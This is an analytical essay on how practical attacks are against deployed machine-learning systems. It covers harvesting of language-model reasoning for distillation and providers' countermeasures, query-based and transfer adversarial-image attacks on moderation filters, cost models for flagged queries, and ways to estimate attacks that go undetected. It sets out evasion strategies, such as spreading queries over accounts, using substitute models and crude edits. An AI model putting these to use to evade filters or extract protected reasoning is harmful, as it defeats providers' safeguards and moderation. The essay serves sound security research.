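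Blocking requests for hidden reasoning has an advantage over banning accounts because, if the provider can recognise such a request from its content, it doesn't have to know which accounts belong together or wait for evidence to build up. Spreading the same requests over more accounts then does little to help the attacker.

OpenAI has also made its models' reasoning harder to extract. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI's testers extracted protected reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that models trained on the exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it. This suggests that withholding the exact reasoning makes harvested data less useful, though an attacker can still train a model on summaries and final answers.

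Defenses against copying can also harm honest customers. O'Shei objects that these customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. The Chinese report puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's system below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, a customer who sends 10,000 requests could have up to ten blocked. Customers may have to pay for blocked requests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

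### What Anthropic can measure

The reported fall of 90% to 99% probably refers only to the reasoning that distillers collect. Anthropic said the number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is the same as a fall of 90% to 99%. The number of ordinary answers they collect may have fallen much less.

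The company can count only the extraction that it recognises. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Says New Claude Defenses Cut AI Reasoning Extraction*, accordingly describes a fall in "suspected" extraction. Suppose Anthropic could see a share v of all extraction before the change, and that this visible part then fell by a share r. If the hidden part stayed the same, extraction as a whole fell by

v · r

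A reported fall of 90% to 99% would mean a real fall of 72% to 79% if v is 80%, or 45% to 50% if v is 50%. The real fall would be smaller still if some distillers switched to methods that Anthropic doesn't recognise. Anthropic can't calculate v from its own logs, because that would require knowing how much it had missed.

Anthropic also can't see what happens to the data afterwards. A distiller who gets a tenth as much reasoning may keep much more than a tenth of the benefit, since the first examples often help the most. In Khilar's test with SmolLM2, a tenth of the queries gave almost half of the gain. A distiller who gives up on Claude may also switch to another company's model, which would look like a success in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, which could reveal some of these switches.

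Tests like OpenAI's avoid part of the problem because the testers know how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. The provider can also train a model on whatever the testers obtain to see how much it learns. But such tests cover only the methods the testers try, and real distillers may know others.

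## What makes an attack practical against a deployed system

The fifth premise is that an undetected attack is a practical one. But staying undetected is only one of five conditions that a practical attack has to meet:

- The attacker can afford it.
- It works with the access that the attacker really has.
- It succeeds often enough for the attacker's purpose.
- It stays undetected for long enough.
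- It works better than simpler ways of getting the same result.

How long an attack must last depends on its purpose. Someone copying a model keeps the answers even if the provider closes the account the next day. But the war-film frame has to stay up to be of use to the person who posted it, so a moderator who removes it after an hour undoes the attack, however few queries it took.

### What queries cost in money

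Image recognition services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries when Feng and colleagues worked out the cost of their adaptive attacks in 2023. The extra queries needed to get past a detector cost less than a dollar for NES on CIFAR-10 and at most about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. Tuning an attack took about 1,000 more queries, but only once for each kind of picture.

These figures leave out failed attempts. HopSkipJump failed against Blacklight on half of the ImageNet pictures. If each failure used all 100,000 allowed queries, each success took about 128,000 queries including failures, or $128 to $191. That cost might deter someone who wants to post one picture for fun, but hardly anyone with a commercial motive. An attack that needs 20 queries costs two or three cents.

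Query prices are a bigger problem for researchers than for attackers. A researcher who compares eight attacks on 200 pictures, with 1,000 queries per picture for each attack, pays for 1.6 million queries. Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier tests on commercial systems often used only three to five pictures because of the cost. As a result, there is much less evidence about commercial systems than about research classifiers.

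### What flagged queries cost

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure of cost for a system that filters out bad content. A social media site expects people to upload holiday photographs and charges nothing for them. A picture that the filter recognises as violent or pornographic can lead to a warning, a restriction or a ban. They therefore propose the cost

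Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the total number of queries, and c₀ is the base cost of each. Q_flagged is the number of queries that the classifier puts in the forbidden class, and c_flagged is the additional cost of each flagged query.

Their test on a commercial detector of explicit images gives a worked example. They compared RayS with their redesigned version of it, both at a median change of 32/255. Meta's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations, so Debenedetti and colleagues allowed seven flags per account. Suppose that a new account costs $1 and 1,000 queries cost $1.50:

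| | RayS | Redesigned RayS |
|---|---|---|
| Total queries | 225 | 311 |
| Flagged queries | 172 | 79 |
| Cost of queries | $0.34 | $0.47 |
| Accounts needed | 25 | 12 |
| Total cost | $25.34 | $12.47 |

RayS sends 28% fewer queries but costs twice as much. The exact price of an account hardly matters, because the redesigned attack sends 86 more queries but is flagged 93 fewer times, which makes it cheaper whenever a flag costs at least as much as a query.

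Existing attacks rank the same by flagged queries as by total queries. For changes measured by the ℓ2 norm, HopSkipJump does best on both counts, followed by Sign-OPT, the Boundary Attack and OPT. For the ℓ∞ norm, RayS beats HopSkipJump on both. No choice of c₀ and c_flagged can change this order, because the better attack in each pair sends fewer total queries and fewer flagged ones. The gaps between attacks do differ between the two counts, since the Boundary Attack sends less than half as many queries as OPT but gets 77% as many flags.

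Only redesigned attacks get fewer flags by sending more queries. The redesigned OPT gets 686 flags, compared with 953 for HopSkipJump, but sends about 1.7 million queries instead of 1,752. This helps the attacker only if avoiding one flag is worth sending at least 6,300 ordinary queries. Debenedetti and colleagues guess, from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, that it is worth between 1,000 and 10,000. At seven flags per account, the attacker would need 98 accounts, each uploading about 17,000 pictures. This would take about a week under Twitter's limit of 2,400 posts a day. Debenedetti and colleagues call their ℓ2 attacks "likely impractical".

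Using fewer queries helps an attacker on a moderated site, mainly because it usually means fewer flags. Soft-label attacks tend to raise many flags because they typically start from the forbidden picture and send only queries that the classifier flags. Training a substitute model on the target's answers also raises flags, because the attacker needs the target to label some forbidden pictures.

Flags deter an attacker only where someone penalizes them. The detector in the worked example was a paid service built to receive explicit pictures, and it charges the same for each picture. If a site buys its filter from such a service, an attacker who knows which one could also become a customer and submit images that get flagged there without losing an account on the site.

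### What attackers are assumed to know

Much of the research assumes more access than many attackers have. Suya and colleagues sort the 164 attacks in their survey by four assumptions: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, what the API returns, how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's, and how much data the attacker has. They treat the availability of ready-made public models separately.

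Attackers' ability to query the target model varies widely. Someone who writes malware for a particular company may have no way to query that company's malware filter beforehand. At the other extreme, the model may run on the attacker's own device, in an encrypted part of the chip. The attacker can't see its internals but can query it without limit. The provider may have no log of those queries, in which case a detection threshold is irrelevant.

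These differences also make published query counts hard to compare. Suya and colleagues found papers in which a new attack beat older attacks that had been given less information. In one case, they gave the older attack public substitute models as well, and this overturned the paper's claim. A reported reduction in queries may therefore come mostly from what the attacker knows beforehand rather than from the method.

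More information doesn't always lead to a better attack. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to APIs that return scores for only the top few classes. Their attack was the best yet for such APIs, but it did worse than attacks given only the top class, because researchers have spent much more effort on those.

Suya and colleagues also object to comparing transfer attacks by the number of computing steps, because a step takes longer in some attacks than in others. An attacker with limited time wants the attack that succeeds most often in that time. Some attacks did considerably better when the researchers compared them over the same running time.

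The file format can also hinder an attack. Research attacks often change colours by far less than one of the 255 steps, but a commercial service accepts only whole steps, so many attacks don't work on it without modification. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is probably why the commercial detector was much harder to fool than their research classifiers. The redesigned RayS needed a median change of 8/255 on the research classifiers, a quarter of what it needed on the commercial detector.

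### Results on commercial services

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) tested its attack on four commercial services that label the contents of photographs. It compared the attack with ADBA, the strongest earlier attack in the paper's other tests.

| Service | ADBA, change up to 0.05 | New attack, change up to 0.05 | Median queries | New attack, change up to 0.10 | Median queries |
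|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 53% | 100% | 21 | 100% | 15 |
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 23 | 100% | 16 |
| Baidu | 65% | 90% | 21 | 99% | 16 |
| Tencent | 33% | 75% | 23 | 97% | 17 |

These results easily meet the first condition and show that the attack works with an ordinary customer's access. They are less informative about moderation, because the attack was untargeted and a change to a similar label was enough, whereas evading moderation requires making an explicit picture pass as harmless. Debenedetti and colleagues needed hundreds of queries and a median change of about 0.125 to do that, although part of the difference must come from their older attack.

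### Models that resist without detecting anything

A provider can make an attack less reliable without looking at the logs by using adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the classifier to label them correctly. The classifier treats every query alike, so this defense raises no false alarms and doesn't depend on accounts or thresholds.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports how often its attack fooled such models within 1,000 queries:

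| Classifier | Largest change allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.05 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.05 | 21% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.05 | 97.5% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 0.03 | 27% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 0.05 | 48.5% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 0.08 | 73% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 0.10 | 86.5% |

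The ordinary and adversarially trained networks have different designs, so training may not explain the whole difference, but the gap is very large. The protection is also limited to small changes. The ImageNet model was trained against changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, and the attack succeeds steadily more often as changes grow beyond that.

Adversarial training could also make attacks easier to detect. On ImageNet, successful attacks took a median of 90 queries against the adversarially trained model and 36 against the ordinary one. Many detectors that miss a 36-query attack would have a better chance of catching one that takes 90.

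Whether a 21% success rate is good enough depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who has to get one particular picture past the filter will probably fail. If any of five similar pictures would do, the chance that at least one gets through is about 69%, assuming the attempts are independent.

### Compression and human viewers

A picture that fools a classifier in an experiment may no longer fool it after a website has processed the picture. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested finished pictures by saving them as JPEG files, a format that discards fine detail. They also trained a simple detector to recognise altered pictures by their frequencies, and asked 127 people how altered the pictures looked.

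The paper that introduced the ECLIPSE attack tested it on a standard research classifier that returned soft labels, not on a commercial service. The attack had to make the classifier label a picture of a cat as a dog. ECLIPSE smooths its changes to the picture and uses a substitute model to decide where to make them. The paper compared it with three known attacks, and the first two tests used 150 pictures made with each attack.

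| Attack | "Dog" score fell by less than 0.3 after JPEG | Fell by less than 0.05 | Detector's AUC | People who saw little or no alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89% | 19% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Square Attack | 27% | 15% | 0.96 | 9% |
| SimBA | 4% | 2% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 5% | 1% | 0.73 | 82% |

The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen altered picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

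After compression, ECLIPSE probably still succeeds in somewhere between 19% and 89% of cases. Panebianco and colleagues conclude that the rate is 89%, but their data don't support this. That figure is the share of pictures whose "dog" score fell by less than 0.3, and ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score passes 0.5. A picture that starts at 0.55 and loses 0.25 ends at 0.30, and the classifier may well label it a cat again. Only 19% of pictures lost less than 0.05, the paper's own threshold for surviving compression. For SimBA and SimBA-DCT, the median loss was 0.5, so compression undid most of their attacks.

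The Square Attack needed fewer queries than ECLIPSE, but its pictures were the easiest for both the detector and people to recognise. It also failed on 13 of the 150 pictures. ECLIPSE's pictures passed the frequency test completely, but it needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture. Panebianco and colleagues didn't run a stateful detector, which might well have caught such a long search. They accept that an attacker would need several accounts but don't think this makes the attack much less feasible.

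ECLIPSE's overall balance may also look better than it is. The compression and detection tests allowed changes of up to 0.1, while the survey used pictures with changes of at most 0.05. Larger changes tend to survive compression better but also to be easier to see, so the same pictures might not have done well in all three tests.

The survey results may carry over to the January 2026 attack. It allows changes of up to 0.05, the same limit as in the survey, and shifts every colour value by about the same amount. More than half of the people surveyed rated the Square Attack's pictures as "very much visible". The two attacks produce different patterns, but people would probably notice both.

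Visible changes don't always make an attack impractical. Friends of the person who posts the war-film frame will still recognise it through a lot of noise, and only a human moderator is likely to object. The altered pictures that got past the commercial detector were also still explicit. An attacker who doesn't need the change to be invisible has many more options, including some that need no algorithm.

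### Simpler means

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) pointed out that adversarial examples are only one of the methods open to attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies, including Meta and Norton, argue from what they call "abundant real-world evidence" that actual attackers use simple tactics. Their material includes 100 "evasive" phishing pages, which are fake websites made to steal passwords, and entries to a 2021 contest in fooling phishing detectors.

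*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) identified no attacker who had used gradients to make real adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence of such an attack on intrusion detection, which watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this lack of evidence, so it doesn't add a new search of incidents from 2026. It considers blind changes, made without queries or knowledge of the model, the most practical attack on intrusion detection.

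Lists of incidents also need careful reading, because some cases show that an attack is possible but not that anyone has a use for it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews "real-world" cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack wouldn't have given a real attacker what they wanted.

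The claim that "real attackers don't compute gradients" doesn't imply that they don't send queries. The Boundary Attack computes no gradients but sends thousands of queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real adversary might use fuzzing, trying many random changes and keeping the best. Fuzzing the live system would also be a query-based attack, and probably a less efficient one. Real attackers do use APIs on a large scale, as the campaigns to copy language models show, but those campaigns took millions of queries.

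The cost of flags helps explain why simple tactics are hard to beat on a moderated site. Suppose that an attack always succeeds after 20 queries and that the filter flags half of them, about the lowest share that Debenedetti and colleagues measured for existing attacks. Each picture then costs ten flags. Now suppose someone just crops or blurs pictures and posts them, and a share p get through. Each success costs on average

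(1 − p) / p

flags. At p = 20% this is four flags, so the crude method is cheaper even though it fails four times out of five. It only becomes more expensive when p falls below one in eleven. The comparison assumes that the attacker can keep trying with other edits or other pictures, each with the same chance.

A transfer attack does even better if a good substitute model is available. Cai and colleagues measured a 54% first-query success rate on a research classifier, and at that rate the attack would draw 0.85 flags per success. If an account is allowed seven flags, about eight pictures would get through, compared with fewer than two for the crude method at p = 20%. The attacker does have to compute gradients, but can do so on a public model with free software. If simple edits stop working, a transfer attack is the most likely next step.

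Some people alter pictures to get past filters. Debenedetti and colleagues cite *Stealthy Porn*, a 2019 study of real-world adversarial images used for illicit promotion online. But people may need to alter pictures without needing an optimised attack to do it.

### Whether missing reports mean missing attacks

The lack of reported attacks may only mean that nobody noticed any that happened. This explanation is most plausible for attacks that need few queries, since those are supposed to escape notice.

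Suppose that each attack has a chance r of becoming publicly known, independently of the others. If N attacks take place, the chance that none becomes known is (1 − r)^N. After a period without any reports, one can therefore say with 95% confidence only that there were fewer than about

3 / r

attacks. If one attack in ten becomes known, that is about 30. If one in 10,000 does, it is 30,000. The lack of reports is good evidence against frequent long attacks that set off many alarms, but says little about short ones until someone has measured r.

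A provider could estimate r by attacking its own live service without telling the staff who watch for attacks. If the staff noticed two of 200 planted attacks, r would be at most about 1%, because the public hears of only some of the attacks that a provider notices. Testers can plant only attacks that use methods they know, so r could be even lower for other methods.

The provider could also start from harmful content that got through, instead of from alarms. Users report some violent pictures that a filter has passed, and moderators find others in random checks. The provider could save those pictures again as JPEG files and run them back through the filter. If the filter now flags many of them, fragile alterations probably got them through the first time. In the tests by Panebianco and colleagues, this would have exposed most pictures from SimBA and SimBA-DCT, but fewer from ECLIPSE. The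 provider could then search its logs for earlier versions of the same pictures. Finding some would suggest a query-based attack. If there are none, the pictures may come from a transfer attack, from queries to another service or from simple editing.

The 100 phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined had evaded detection, so they are more convincing evidence than a lack of alarms. But the sample is small, and even if none of the pages came from an optimised attack, the true share among such pages could be as high as about 3%. It may also be impossible to tell from a finished page how its maker produced it.

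Two independent searches would even allow a rough estimate of the attacks that nobody found. If user reports uncover n₁ attacks, a search of the logs uncovers n₂, and m attacks appear in both, the total is about

n₁ · n₂ / m

With 40 attacks found through user reports, 30 in the logs and 12 in both, the estimated total is 100, of which 42 remain undiscovered. This estimate would be too low if clumsy attacks were easier to find by both methods, which seems likely. A short, careful attack could escape both searches, and the overlap between them would not reveal it.
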